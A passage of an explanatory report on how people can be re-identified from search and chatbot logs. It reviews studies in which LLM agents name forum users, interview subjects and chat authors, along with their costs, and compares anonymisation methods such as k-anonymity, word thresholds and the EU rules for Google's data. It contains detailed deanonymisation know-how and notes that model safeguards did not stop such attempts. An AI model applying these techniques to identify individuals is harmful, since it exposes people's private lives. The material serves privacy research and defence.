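The split Reddit accounts have a different weakness, which is that two halves of one account are likely to be more similar than an official account and a secret one, whose owner may deliberately write about other things. This matters less for search logs, because someone who uses two search engines, or who gets a new code after a year, usually isn't trying to behave like two different people. If the results for comments also hold for search logs, a holder that gave each user a new code every year would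 do little to protect its most active users. The test provides little evidence about occasional users, since everyone in it had written at least 100 comments on each side of the gap.

The figures for very large groups are extrapolations. As Lermen and colleagues increased the number of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by around nine percentage points. If that continued, recall would be about 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. The trend is steady over the range they measured, so the million-account figure is a reasonable rough guess. The 100 million figure extends the trend more than a thousandfold beyond the data, and nobody has checked whether it holds that far. Both figures also assume that every target has a match.

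The models may have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit, though probably not LinkedIn profiles. They doubt that memory alone explains their results, because the attacks worked better when the models reasoned for longer. On the film comments, for instance, more reasoning doubled recall at 99% precision.

Later evidence weakens this argument. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Longer reasoning helped most with accounts the model had rated as only a little familiar, raising accuracy by about 36 percentage points. There were only 19 such accounts,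 but the result suggests that reasoning can also help a model recall information it has only partly memorized, so better results from longer reasoning do not rule out memory.

People in a log face much the same risk whether a model identifies them by searching the web or from its training data. The same model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Nobody had ever published those reviews or their authors' names, so the model could not have memorized them. It must have used other information about the reviewers in its training data, much as the Netflix attack used IMDb.

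Memory affects who is at risk. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there at all. A person who searches every day but publishes nothing would be hard to identify from memory, though an agent with web access might still find them through an employer's staff page.

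In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to separate what models recall about people from what they find by searching the web. They generated 822 artificial interviews from the public web pages of real people and had models try to work out whom each was based on. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search. With it, two of the three identified almost half. In about half of those successes, the model searched for the person's name before any result had mentioned it.

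Older work also suggests that a model's memory helps it identify mainly well-known people. According to Lermen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus found that models could often identify people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymized court decisions.

### Newer models and the cost of an attack

Nobody appears to have repeated the Hacker News and Reddit matching tests with models from late 2026, but results on other tasks suggest that newer models would do better. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the writers of almost twice as many Reddit comments as Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. Wen and Li compared models on 143 of their interviews in which at least one model had named the interviewee. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the interviewees, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95%. GPT-4.1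 Mini is a small model, so part of this difference is due to size rather than release date.

Newer models can also judge fairly well when they are right. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, its answer was correct 87% of the time, and an attacker could ignore the other answers. But in 0.3% of all its answers, or 3,000 in a million, the model named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. If only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attacker would need an error rate of one in a million. The tasks are different, and a cut-off above 80% would remove some of these errors, but the gap is large.

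Lermen and colleagues think that models mainly lower the cost of identifying people and do not find clues a skilled investigator would miss. Their agent cost $1 to $4 per attempt and succeeded 67% of the time, so each correctly named Hacker News user cost roughly $1.50 to $6. Thees and colleagues got a similar result with location data rather than text. They simulated phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland, and their agents correctly named 18 of them. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or a little over $5 per correct name.

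Using an agent to identify all 658,000 people in the AOL file would cost between about $0.7 million and $2.6 million, at $1 to $4 each. A large company or an intelligence service could afford this, but someone who is merely curious could not. An attacker could spend less by first using a cheaper model to find the histories with the most personal detail, then running the agent only on those.

The attack also takes less skill than it used to. Ko and colleagues tested two general-purpose models on a small version of the Netflix task, with 1,000 records and instructions in plain English. Given only two ratings, with imprecise scores and dates, GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time. The program that Narayanan and Shmatikov had designed for this purpose was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on its settings, and Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, at 53%. With four ratings, both models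 did better than the program.

The prices above are for linked histories and location trails. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) attacked a sample of the separate queries that Google must share in the EU. Each match that Google confirmed took them about three hours of work, or €105. That figure covers their time, including planning, but not Gemini fees, so it can't be compared directly with the few dollars per name in the other studies. They still consider it too low to deter an attacker.

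## Whether the results carry over to chat logs

The forum users in the tests above wrote for other people to read, and an attacker could compare their posts with their public profiles. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter is writing in private, so the chat may reveal more about its author than a forum post does, but an attacker may find less to compare it with.

### How chats differ from public posts

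People often tell chatbots about sensitive matters. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 51% of real ChatGPT conversations about health, and in more than half of those about mental health. A chatbot's questions can also lead users to reveal more than they intended. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a search for "knee pain" reveals little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may then mention when and where it happened and what they were doing.

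Users also paste documents into chats. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found details that could identify someone in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who wants a contract or a doctor's letter translated will often paste in the whole text, including names. If those details are about a client or a patient, an attacker who assumes they are about the user will identify the wrong person.

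Chats are longer than search queries, but much of the text comes from the chatbot. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) reports that users contribute a median of 45 words per conversation in WildChat, a large public collection of chats. That is about as long as a typical Reddit post (43 words) and much shorter than a typical blog post (335). The letter from the woman in Leuven is far longer than most of what people type into chatbots.

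Few chats have a matching published text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) cites an exception in which researchers matched ChatGPT logs to published articles that contained the chatbot's text. Usually an attacker has to look up facts from the chat online, for example on a school's staff page. If those facts appear nowhere online, a stranger has little evidence of who wrote the chat, though a colleague might still recognize the author.

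### Interviews with scientists

The best-known tests on conversations with an AI use interviews rather than ordinary chats. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some identifying details removed, in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. It asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from initial idea to final output.

Li had a model pick out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. It gave very high confidence ratings for seven interviews. Li read these transcripts and compared their methods, results, timelines and teams with those in the publications, which confirmed six matches. In the seventh case, the paper was probably still under review. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents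 and took about four minutes.

Finding the publication does not always identify the person. Some of the six had described a thesis, which has a single author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interviewee also mentioned doing the lab work or supervising the project.

Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of them and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers accepted nine of the names and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. That gives a precision of 82%, but it rests on the researchers' own judgment, since they had no list of true names. Ko and colleagues, who also studied the scientists' interviews, confirmed six matches but could not tell whether they were the same six matches as Li's.

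The models' safeguards did not prevent these attempts. Li reported the matches to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Scientists with published work are easy targets because a research project is nearly unique. They describe it in technical terms that few others use, and public databases list the resulting paper with its authors' names. The interviewer also asked them for the information an attacker needs. In the artificial interviews that Wen and Li generated from real people's web pages, models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. Actors share each film with a large cast, so a film credit does less to identify any one of them.

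Both main studies selected scientists who had discussed their research. Li matched six people, about 5% of all 125 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues matched nine, about 7%. Wen and Li also tested the full set of 1,250 interviews, most with people in other occupations, and confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%. They found a higher rate among the scientists than among the other groups.

A single run of Wen and Li's agent was not reliable. It reported a high-confidence match for 124 interviews, but in 60 of them it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. They therefore accepted a person only if the agent gave the same name in at least three of four runs. This removes most lucky guesses, but a model can still make the same mistake three times. A stronger model might also have found more people, since they used a small one, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of this work.

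The 3.4% is a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals than six out of 24 or nine out of 33. It may still be too high for a typical chat, because every interviewee had answered a series of questions about their work.

### Public chat collections

Researchers who want to study real chats mostly use two public collections. Users of one, WildChat, got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed in return that their conversations could be shared. A recent version holds almost 3.2 million conversations, not counting toxic ones. Each comes with the user's country, state and hashed IP address. The hash stays the same from one conversation to the next, so it can link a user's conversations, but imperfectly, because a household can share an address and one person can use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) calls these links far less reliable than the account logins and cookies that identify users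 of Microsoft's Copilot.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from two websites where people tried out and compared models in 2023. The conversations came from up to 210,000 IP addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). The fields described in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) include the model, the language and whether personal details were redacted, but no user ID, so conversations by the same person are not linked. Anyone who downloads the data must accept a license from LMSYS that forbids attempts to identify people.

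Pham and colleagues tested whether a chatbot company could recognize its customers after they switched to a service that forwards messages without their names. They used WildChat and SWE-Chat, a smaller collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents. The simulated company knew who had written the older conversations. It turned every conversation into an embedding and matched each new conversation to the most similar old one.

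| | SWE-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Returning users in the test | about 30 | about 500 to 1,500 |
| Returning users with at least one chat correctly linked | 50% to 75% | up to about 10% |
| The same share for random guessing | 5% or less | 1% or less |
| New users with at least one chat wrongly linked | up to 10% | up to 10% |

The programmers were probably easier to recognize because many of them kept working on the same project. Pham and colleagues had removed file paths, web addresses and project names, but a person who asked about a payment system in March may well ask about it again in June.

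If half the people behind the anonymous WildChat chats are returning users, and an attacker links 10% of returning users correctly and 10% of new users wrongly, at most half of the attacker's matches would be correct. Most ordinary users in this test were therefore fairly safe, and an attacker could not have trusted its matches. For SWE-Chat, the same calculation gives at most 83% to 88% correct matches.

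Lermen and colleagues got most of their improvement by having a model read a shortlist of likely matches. Pham and colleagues tried something similar in preliminary experiments, but it did not help, possibly because a 45-word chat contains few facts for a model to reason about.

Some of a person's chats can still be linked to each other after user codes are deleted from a chat log. Pham and colleagues also grouped the anonymous conversations by likely author, without older chats to match them to. On WildChat, their groupings scored 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups.

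These experiments link a chat to a known account, not to a name. The company in the test would have the name on file, and a rival chatbot company that received a released log might too, if the two shared some users. An outsider without such records would still have to identify the person.

Ko and colleagues tried to identify who wrote real chats. They started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group, in which at most 12 people could have written them. A model selected 30 conversations with personal content, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. An agent then read all 30 together and searched the web. It narrowed the search by place and employer, then by research topic, and compared events in the chats with people's public career histories. It correctly named one member of the group.

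This comes closest to a direct test on ordinary chats, but it is very small. The researchers could check the name against the group's membership, but they had no record of who wrote which session. The person was also a researcher with publications, as in the interview studies. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group of people.

### What survives when names are removed

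Suppose the woman in Leuven pastes her letter into a chatbot, and the chatbot asks whether the stairs affect anything besides her lessons. She replies that since the lift broke she can't reach the beehives her pupils keep on the roof. The company later runs the conversation through software that removes names, places and dates.

| Detail in the invented conversation | After name removal |
|---|---|
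| Her first name and the head teacher's name | Removed |
| The school's name and "Leuven" | Removed |
| An accident in 2019 | The year is gone, the accident remains |
| Eleven years as a chemistry teacher | Unchanged |
| Her wheelchair | Unchanged |
| Pupils who keep bees on the school roof | Unchanged |
| Dutch text with Belgian school terms | Unchanged |

The language still suggests that the user lives in Flanders. Suppose four secondary schools there have written online about beehives on their roofs. Their staff pages list nine chemistry teachers in total, and a photograph of an open day shows one of them in a wheelchair. An agent could then find her even if her chats never mentioned her name or town. But if her school had never mentioned the bees online, the agent would have to consider every chemistry teacher in Flanders, and most staff pages do not show who uses a wheelchair.

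Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much information survives this kind of removal. They ran WildChat conversations through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaces personal identifiers with asterisks. A model summarized each original conversation and split it into separate facts. They gave a simulated attacker three of these facts, reworded, and it picked the redacted conversation that matched them best. Another model then scored how much of the original information the chosen conversation still revealed, from 0 (all of it) to 1 (none).

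The redacted conversations scored 0.26 on average, which Xin and colleagues interpret as 74% of the information remaining. They got the same score for patient descriptions from medical exam questions. Unredacted conversations scored 0.15, or 85% by the same measure, so removing identifiers hid only about 11 percentage points more of the information. The attacker picked the right conversation 97% of the time before redaction and 82% after it.

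This attacker already knew three facts from the conversation and who they were about. A colleague of the woman in Leuven might know about the wheelchair, the chemistry lessons and the bees, and could use those facts to find her chat and read the rest. The test does not measure whether a stranger could work out her name from the chat.

Models did much worse when they had only the text. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, asked several models to name the people in 7,673 anonymized decisions of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. Only two models named anyone correctly, and both named the same one person. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, only the 50 decisions for which other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it offered no names. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it not to guess. But on Wikipedia biographies with the names removed,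 GPT-4 got at least part of the name right 71% of the time.

The court's anonymization was better than what most chats receive, because staff, helped by software, decide what to remove. But the models also lacked outside information. Nyffenegger and colleagues had used newspaper articles to identify the people in seven decisions by hand. Without the articles, no model could name any of the seven. When a search program supplied passages from a collection that included the articles, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in five cases.

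*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites the study as evidence that the current risk is low for well-anonymized Swiss decisions. That conclusion was fair for models that couldn't search the web, but current agents can look for the newspaper articles themselves, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with such an agent.

### Tools that rewrite the text

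A holder can also have a language model rewrite a conversation so that it reveals less about its author. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews, each of which an agent had already traced to one person or a few candidates. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again.

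The last column of the table measures how useful the altered text still is. It shows how many connections a model could still recover between a person's background and what that person said about AI.

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a Microsoft tool that masks names and similar details | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| A model with detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23 to 33 | 97% |
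| A model with a short instruction to anonymize | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| An earlier tool that guesses eight personal traits and rewrites until the guesses fail | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |

AURA does better because it isn't limited to a fixed list of traits. It starts with the earlier tool's eight traits, and a model with web search then adds other details that might identify this particular person, such as the bees on the roof. Another model removes those details and writes several replacements for each gap. AURA then selects the version that reveals least, using the most useful one if there is a tie. The woman's letter might become a request from a teacher with a disability for a more accessible classroom. A reader could still learn what she used the chatbot for, but not that she teaches chemistry.

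Li and colleagues designed AURA and ran the comparison themselves, and they warn that AURA might not withstand future models. Even among the three models they used, GPT-5.4-mini identified six or seven people from AURA's versions, while Gemini 3 Flash identified at most three. AURA also offers no mathematical guarantee, so a data holder would have to test its output again whenever a better model appeared.

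Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with false ones. In the 143 artificial interviews they had used to compare models, this lowered the average success rate from 75% to 34%, while masking names lowered it only to 62%. After name masking, at least one of the 12 model setups still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Some models still gave the right name despite the false details, treating them as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest of the text.

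Changing someone's writing style offers little protection if the topics they discuss identify them. Pham and colleagues tested a tool that made every message formal, and another that masked names and removed quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither made much difference to how many users the attacker could link. The attacker needs only one recognizable conversation per person, so a tool has to disguise every conversation that person has.

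Rewriting a chat log protects people's privacy best when it makes the facts themselves vaguer, but this also makes the log less informative. An organization that only wants to report what people use its chatbot for can publish privacy-protecting statistics instead of any text.

### Where no direct test exists

The evidence that people can be re-identified from chat logs is strongest for those whose work appears online under their own names. An agent can sometimes identify them from one detailed conversation, even after a company has masked the obvious identifiers. For other users the evidence is indirect. Most chats are short, and the WildChat results suggest that they are hard to link even to an account the attacker already knows.

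Nobody appears to have given an agent a large, representative sample of ordinary chats and checked its answers against the users' real names. Outside researchers can't easily do so, because the public collections don't come with those names. A chatbot company could run the test on its own logs and publish only the totals. It would need to report results separately for short chats and for those with pasted documents, since an average over all chats would hide the people most at risk.

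Researchers also have not tested whether people can be identified from long histories of linked chats. The closest evidence is the AOL experiment, in which an agent produced plausible names for ten of 40 selected search histories. Chats often contain more detail than queries, so people could well be easier to identify from their chat histories.

If a court orders a company to hand over chats, a litigant who already knows one of the writers would be in much the same position as the attacker in Xin and colleagues' study. That attacker still found the right conversation about four times out of five after names were removed.

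## Removing rare queries and hiding people in groups

An attacker could find the chemistry teacher in Leuven because nobody else fits every detail in her letter. A data holder can try to prevent this by altering or deleting details until several people fit. Statisticians have long done this with tables. In search logs, it usually means leaving out queries that few people have typed. Google, DuckDuckGo and the European Commission have each designed a version of this method for Google's search data, and the versions differ mainly in which parts of a query have to be common.

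### How k-anonymity works and where it fails

A few ordinary facts are often enough to single someone out. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) notes that 44% of people in the 2010 US census were the only person of their age and sex in their census block. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998 to deal with this problem.

The holder first chooses the attributes that an attacker might know from elsewhere, the quasi-identifiers. A file is k-anonymous if, for every record, at least *k* records (counting that one) have the same values for all the chosen attributes. If *y*(*Q*) stands for the values of record *y* on the chosen attributes *Q*, every record *y* must satisfy:

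number of records *z* with *z*(*Q*) = *y*(*Q*) ≥ *k*

The smallest useful *k* is 2, and 5 is a common choice. In this invented file, the quasi-identifiers are postcode and birth year.

| Record | Original postcode and birth year | Released postcode and birth year | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3000, 1971 | 300*, 1970s | debt advice |
| 2 | 3001, 1978 | 300*, 1970s | debt advice |
| 3 | 3010, 1982 | 301*, 1980s | pregnancy test |
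| 4 | 3012, 1985 | 301*, 1980s | hay fever |
| 5 | 3018, 1989 | 301*, 1980s | migraine |

The released file is 2-anonymous because the smaller group has two records. Someone who knows only a person's postcode and birth year has at most a 1 in 2 chance of picking the right record.

An attacker can sometimes learn something sensitive about a person without knowing which record is theirs. Suppose record 1 belongs to the woman in Leuven. Her neighbor can't tell which of the first two records is hers, but both people searched for debt advice, so the neighbor learns that she did. Researchers later added a rule called ℓ-diversity, which requires several different sensitive values in each group. Even then, the group as a whole can reveal something. Kumar and colleagues thought it would reveal too much to show that someone in a group of 100 users was looking up suicide methods.

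Outside information can also shrink a group. Suppose a colleague of the man behind record 5 knows which group he is in and assumes he was searching on his own behalf. The colleague can then rule out the pregnancy test. If the colleague also knows that the man doesn't get hay fever, migraine is the only remaining possibility.

A second release can have the same effect. Suppose another search engine publishes its own 2-anonymous file, in which the man's group contains one search for migraine and one for tax forms. If he made the same search on both sites, the two files together reveal that it was migraine, the only search in both groups, even though each file is 2-anonymous on its own.

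One possible defense is to treat every attribute as a quasi-identifier, including the search itself. All members of a group then look identical, and the three searches in the second group might all become "health". According to Cohen, earlier attacks failed against this defense, and nobody had challenged the belief that k-anonymity is safe under it.

Cohen's downcoding attack works. It targets programs that make values coarser in fixed steps, such as from city to country to continent, and never alter a value more than necessary. If the people in the first two records had both lived in postcode 3000, such a program would have left their postcodes unchanged, so an attacker who sees 300* twice knows that the postcodes differ. If only two postcodes begin with 300, one person must live in each.

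Cohen proved that all programs of this kind are vulnerable to downcoding, an attack that can recover much of the hidden data without outside information. An attacker can also use it to write descriptions that each fit exactly one person in the original file, which some researchers treat as evidence that data are not anonymous under EU privacy law. Cohen did not try the attack on existing anonymization software and knew of no free package that always makes the smallest possible change. The result mainly concerns data holders who want to keep as much detail as they can.

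Cohen also attacked a real file. Harvard and MIT had published data on students of their online learning platform, EdX, after experts made the data k-anonymous with *k* = 5 to comply with US student privacy law. Cohen identified three students through LinkedIn and estimated that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. Three students are too few to measure a rate, but identifying them undercuts the argument by defenders of k-anonymity that nobody had broken a file prepared by experts under strict rules.

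### Early attempts with query logs

The EdX file had columns, but in a search log it is unclear what counts as an attribute, and no two people's search histories will ever match. Kumar and colleagues could not see how to apply k-anonymity to such a log, so researchers tried to protect single queries or short stretches of a history instead.

A frequency threshold is a rule that releases a query, word or attribute only if at least a set number of people have used it. After the AOL release, Adar studied in *User 4XXXXX9* what such a threshold would have done to the log. About 90% of the distinct queries appeared only once, and deleting them would have removed just over half of the log.

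Removing rare queries would also have made Thelma Arnold much harder to find. Her searches for other Arnolds and for her home town would have disappeared, as would every credit card and Social Security number in the file. The best remaining clue was a search for the Gwinnett Humane Society, which serves a county of 588,000 people. Deleting queries that appeared twice removed that search as well.

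To apply a threshold, a company normally has to keep rare queries in readable form while it waits to see whether they become common. Adar proposed encrypting them so that a query becomes readable only after enough people have typed it. The system turns the query into a number and splits that number into pieces. With a threshold of three, it picks two pieces at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to the query's number, ignoring multiples of some fixed value. Someone with only one or two of the pieces can learn nothing about the number. If the query's number is 17 and the fixed value is 100, the pieces might be 42, 80 and 95, which add up to 217 and leave 17 once the hundreds are dropped.

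Each time someone types the query, the log stores one piece, and the person's user number determines which one. Someone who types their own credit card number every week therefore keeps adding the same piece and never unlocks the query. But three people may get only two different pieces between them, so unlocking a query can take more than three people. A version with spare pieces makes this less likely. Adar's program took about 13 hours to encrypt a million lines with that version.

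Adar encrypted whole queries because giving each word its own code had failed. In a test on Yahoo's logs, Kumar and colleagues decoded 99% of the 1,000 most common words and 68% of the 16,000 most common, counting only words that occurred in both logs. They compared which codes appeared together, since the frequency of each code was almost useless on its own. When a whole query has a single code, an attacker has no word codes to compare and can decode the query only by having seen it elsewhere.

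A threshold for single queries doesn't protect people whose queries are revealing in combination. Adar gives the example of a user who searches for "Springfield" and later for "Louisiana". Both searches would pass the threshold, because at least 51 American towns are called Springfield and Louisiana had nearly six million residents. Together, though, they could point to Springfield, Louisiana, which had only 395 residents.

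Adar therefore suggested splitting each person's history by interest, so that one user who likes football and cooking would look like two users. The program grouped two queries if they led to some of the same results, had similar spellings or shared enough words. It divided Thelma Arnold's history among 165 apparent users. It put "retirement in new zealand" and "new zealand" under the same apparent user, but assigned "retirement in australia" to a different one.

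To test this, Adar split the histories of 5,546 AOL users in three ways, then used each fragment to search for similar ones. The table shows how many of the closest matches came from the same user.

| Where the history is cut | Same person, among up to 100 closest matches | Same person, when the search found 10 matches or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | 6.4% | 19.1% |
| After an hour without searches | 9.2% | 20.7% |
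| Between interests | 2.3% | 4% |

Splitting by interest worked best because it left the fragments with little in common. But Adar's search compared only the words. A modern embedding can match related words such as "hives" and "beekeeping", so these percentages probably understate what an attacker could do today. Splitting also removes information that researchers want, such as whether football fans look up recipes.

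### Common queries or common words

Google used a frequency threshold when it first had to share search data in Europe. Rivals could get the first dataset from April 1, 2024, according to Google. The company's page doesn't mention the thresholds, but PPC Land describes them in its report on the Commission's full decision:

- Google releases a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. A query that passes stays on an approved list for five years.
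- Google releases the figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users saw that result in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter. If too few did, Google first merges the device types, then the countries.

*A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* (Francis and Dewes, 2026) estimates that these rules omit over 99% of distinct queries and 42% of all searches. Google's figures, which the Commission published only as ranges, are 90% to 100% of distinct queries and 30% to 40% of searches. The paper's estimate for searches is therefore slightly too high or based on a different count, but in both sources the rules remove almost every rare query.

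Like Wolters Kluwer, Francis and Dewes object that a rare query need not identify anyone. Perhaps only one person has ever typed "Do Kellogg's or General Mills products contain GMO ingredients?", but millions could have. Francis and Dewes propose applying the threshold to each word instead of the whole query. The holder would remove user codes, round times to the day and delete queries in which software finds an email address, phone number, street address or similar detail. The holder would then drop any query that contains a rare word.

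*Anonymizing search click-and-query data while maintaining utility*, a set of slides by Jerome, Francis and Dewes (2026), includes a DuckDuckGo employee's example of someone typing "is ct3EZ944f in REI hacked passwords". Many people search for REI, an American retailer, but hardly anyone else would type that password. If every word in a query must occur at least 10 times in a reference log, the password fails the test and the whole query is removed.

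On DuckDuckGo's data, the method removed fewer than 5% of distinct queries but 7.25% of English searches. Francis and Dewes expect the share of searches removed to fall to about 2% at Google's size, since more words would reach the minimum. A filter for rare words should normally remove a larger share of distinct queries than of searches, and neither document explains why this one did the opposite.

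The evidence that the method protects people is weaker. Francis and Dewes reviewed thousands of queries by hand, and the filters caught every problematic one. A sample of that size can show that dangerous queries are uncommon, but it would probably miss a problem that affects one query in a million, and Google handles far more than a million queries. Counting occurrences rather than people also means that someone who looks up their own unusual surname ten times could push it over the minimum. Dewes works for DuckDuckGo, which would receive Google's data. Francis and Dewes both accept that a full privacy analysis would need data that only Google has.

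The next table shows the results of both kinds of test for some invented queries. The Commission's test requires more than 50 people to have typed each word, and Google's requires at least 30 people to have typed the whole query. The last query is the name of a small company's staff website, typed by 40 of its employees.

| Invented query | Is every word common enough? | Is the whole query common enough? |
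|---|---|---|
| weather leuven | Yes | Yes |
| wheelchair teacher discrimination claim leuven | Yes | No |
| track parcel 7QX81KZ204 | No | No |
| brantovex staff portal | No | Yes |

The word test removes details that few people know, such as passwords and parcel numbers. It has no effect on the second query, because many people search for wheelchairs, teachers, discrimination, claims and Leuven, and only the combination is rare. A colleague who saw this query could guess that the chemistry teacher was thinking of taking the school to court. The whole-query test would have removed it, along with the harmless question about cereal.

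### The Commission's five steps

The Commission chose to test words and combined this with other rules. Ted describes five steps, but the decision has four because it combines the second and third.

1. **Cut the links between a user's queries.** Google removes account names, IP addresses, device codes and exact times, and keeps the day. It also leaves out results that draw on personal information in someone's account, such as directions home. From AI Mode, its chatbot-like search, it shares only the first query of a session.
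2. **Drop queries with a rare word or entity.** Every month, Google goes through 13 months of queries from signed-in users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Software first picks out full names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and treats each as one unit. Google splits the rest into single words. A word or unit joins an approved list for five years if more than 50 of these users searched for it, and Google shares a query only if everything in it is on the list.
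3. **Drop the longest queries.** Google removes queries longer than 95% of the distinct queries in the same language. For English, the limit lies somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. Long queries are more likely to contain text that someone pasted by accident.
4. **Coarsen place and device.** Google replaces the location with a region designed to hold 150,000 to 800,000 people, and the device with "desktop", "mobile" or "tablet". At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language that day. If fewer do, Google replaces the region with the country, and if that isn't enough, it drops the query.
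5. **Rejoin refinements.** If a user clicks a suggestion such as "Did you mean", or types a new query that contains the previous one, Google marks the queries as belonging together, up to a maximum of three.

The fifth step usually reveals little more than the final query does. Suppose the teacher types "discrimination claim", then "discrimination claim leuven", then the full query from the table. The full query already contains the other two, so a recipient also learns only how she arrived at it and what she clicked along the way.

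The second step depends heavily on the software that detects names. If it recognizes "An Peeters" as a name, the name passes only if more than 50 people have searched for it. If it misses the name, the rule checks "an" and "peeters" separately, and both pass easily. The five-year list creates another gap. Suppose 60 people look up a shopkeeper during a local scandal. The name stays on the list long after everyone except the shopkeeper has stopped searching for it.

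The fourth step is k-anonymity with *k* = 1,000, but only for place, device and language. Most groups are much larger than this minimum. Ted says that 95% of users are in groups of at least 25,000, and the European Commission puts the figure at 29,000. These groups make it harder to work out which queries came from the same person, but the teacher may still be the only person in her group who typed those words.

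The Commission tightened several rules after publishing its draft in April. The table draws on the full decision and on two PPC Land articles that describe the draft, *EU moves to force Google to open search data to rivals* and a later one.

| Rule | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a word or name | More than 50 signed-in users | The same |
| Maximum query length | Recalculated every week | Calculated from queries made in 2025 |
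| Place | Map squares of at least 3 km² with at least 1,000 signed-in users | Regions of about 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Users who share place, device type and language | At least 50 | At least 1,000 |
| Time spent on a page | Six fixed ranges, from under 10 seconds to over 20 minutes | Five ranges, each covering a fifth of the times in the group |

According to Ted, the larger regions and higher minimum were responses to tests in which Google found more risk than the Commission would accept. Ted also says the Commission excluded sponsored results, but the full decision removes only the advertisers' web addresses. Google must still show where an ad appeared and what users did with it.

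The new length rule may address one of Alphabet's objections, that the limit would rise if people typed longer queries over time. Basing the limit on queries from 2025 should prevent that.

Alphabet also objected that a combination of common words can identify someone. The Commission replied that the method tests whole names and addresses as well as single words, and works together with the other steps. This answers the objection for "An Peeters" plus a street address, but not for the teacher's query, which contains no name or address and is only 46 characters long. The July changes made the groups larger but kept the same minimum for words.

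The three designs differ most in how much they remove.

| | Google, 2024 | DuckDuckGo counterproposal | Commission, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be common | The whole query | Each word | Each word, name, address or number |
| Minimum | 30 signed-in users worldwide in 13 months | For example, 10 occurrences | More than 50 signed-in users in 13 months |
| Form of the data | Totals for each query and result | Separate records | Separate records, with up to three refinements joined |
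| Distinct queries removed | Over 99%, by Francis and Dewes's estimate | Under 5% | 10% to 20% through the word test |

The length limit would remove roughly another 5% of distinct queries under the Commission's method, minus any that the word test had already removed. Raising the minimum for words to 100 users would remove fewer than 10 further percentage points. The Commission could therefore have asked for somewhat more protection against rare words without losing most of the data. But a minimum for single words would remove the teacher's query only if it were high enough to remove words as ordinary as "wheelchair".

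### Why rare queries are hard to give up

Ted lists several ways rival search engines can use rare queries. A rare query can lead to a page that a rival's software has never visited, which the rival can then add to its index. Rare queries also help a rival learn what people mean by unusual wording, and the clicks show which results were useful. According to Ted, users will often find a search engine unacceptable if it answers 90% of queries well and fails on the rest.

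The details in a query that help a search engine can also help an attacker, because each one reduces the number of people likely to have typed it. Suppose 500,000 people live in the region around Leuven. If one in 200 uses a wheelchair, that leaves 2,500 people. If one in 100 of those is a teacher, that leaves 25, and if one in 25 of those is in dispute with an employer, that leaves one. These shares are invented, and the teacher's husband or a union official might have typed the query instead.

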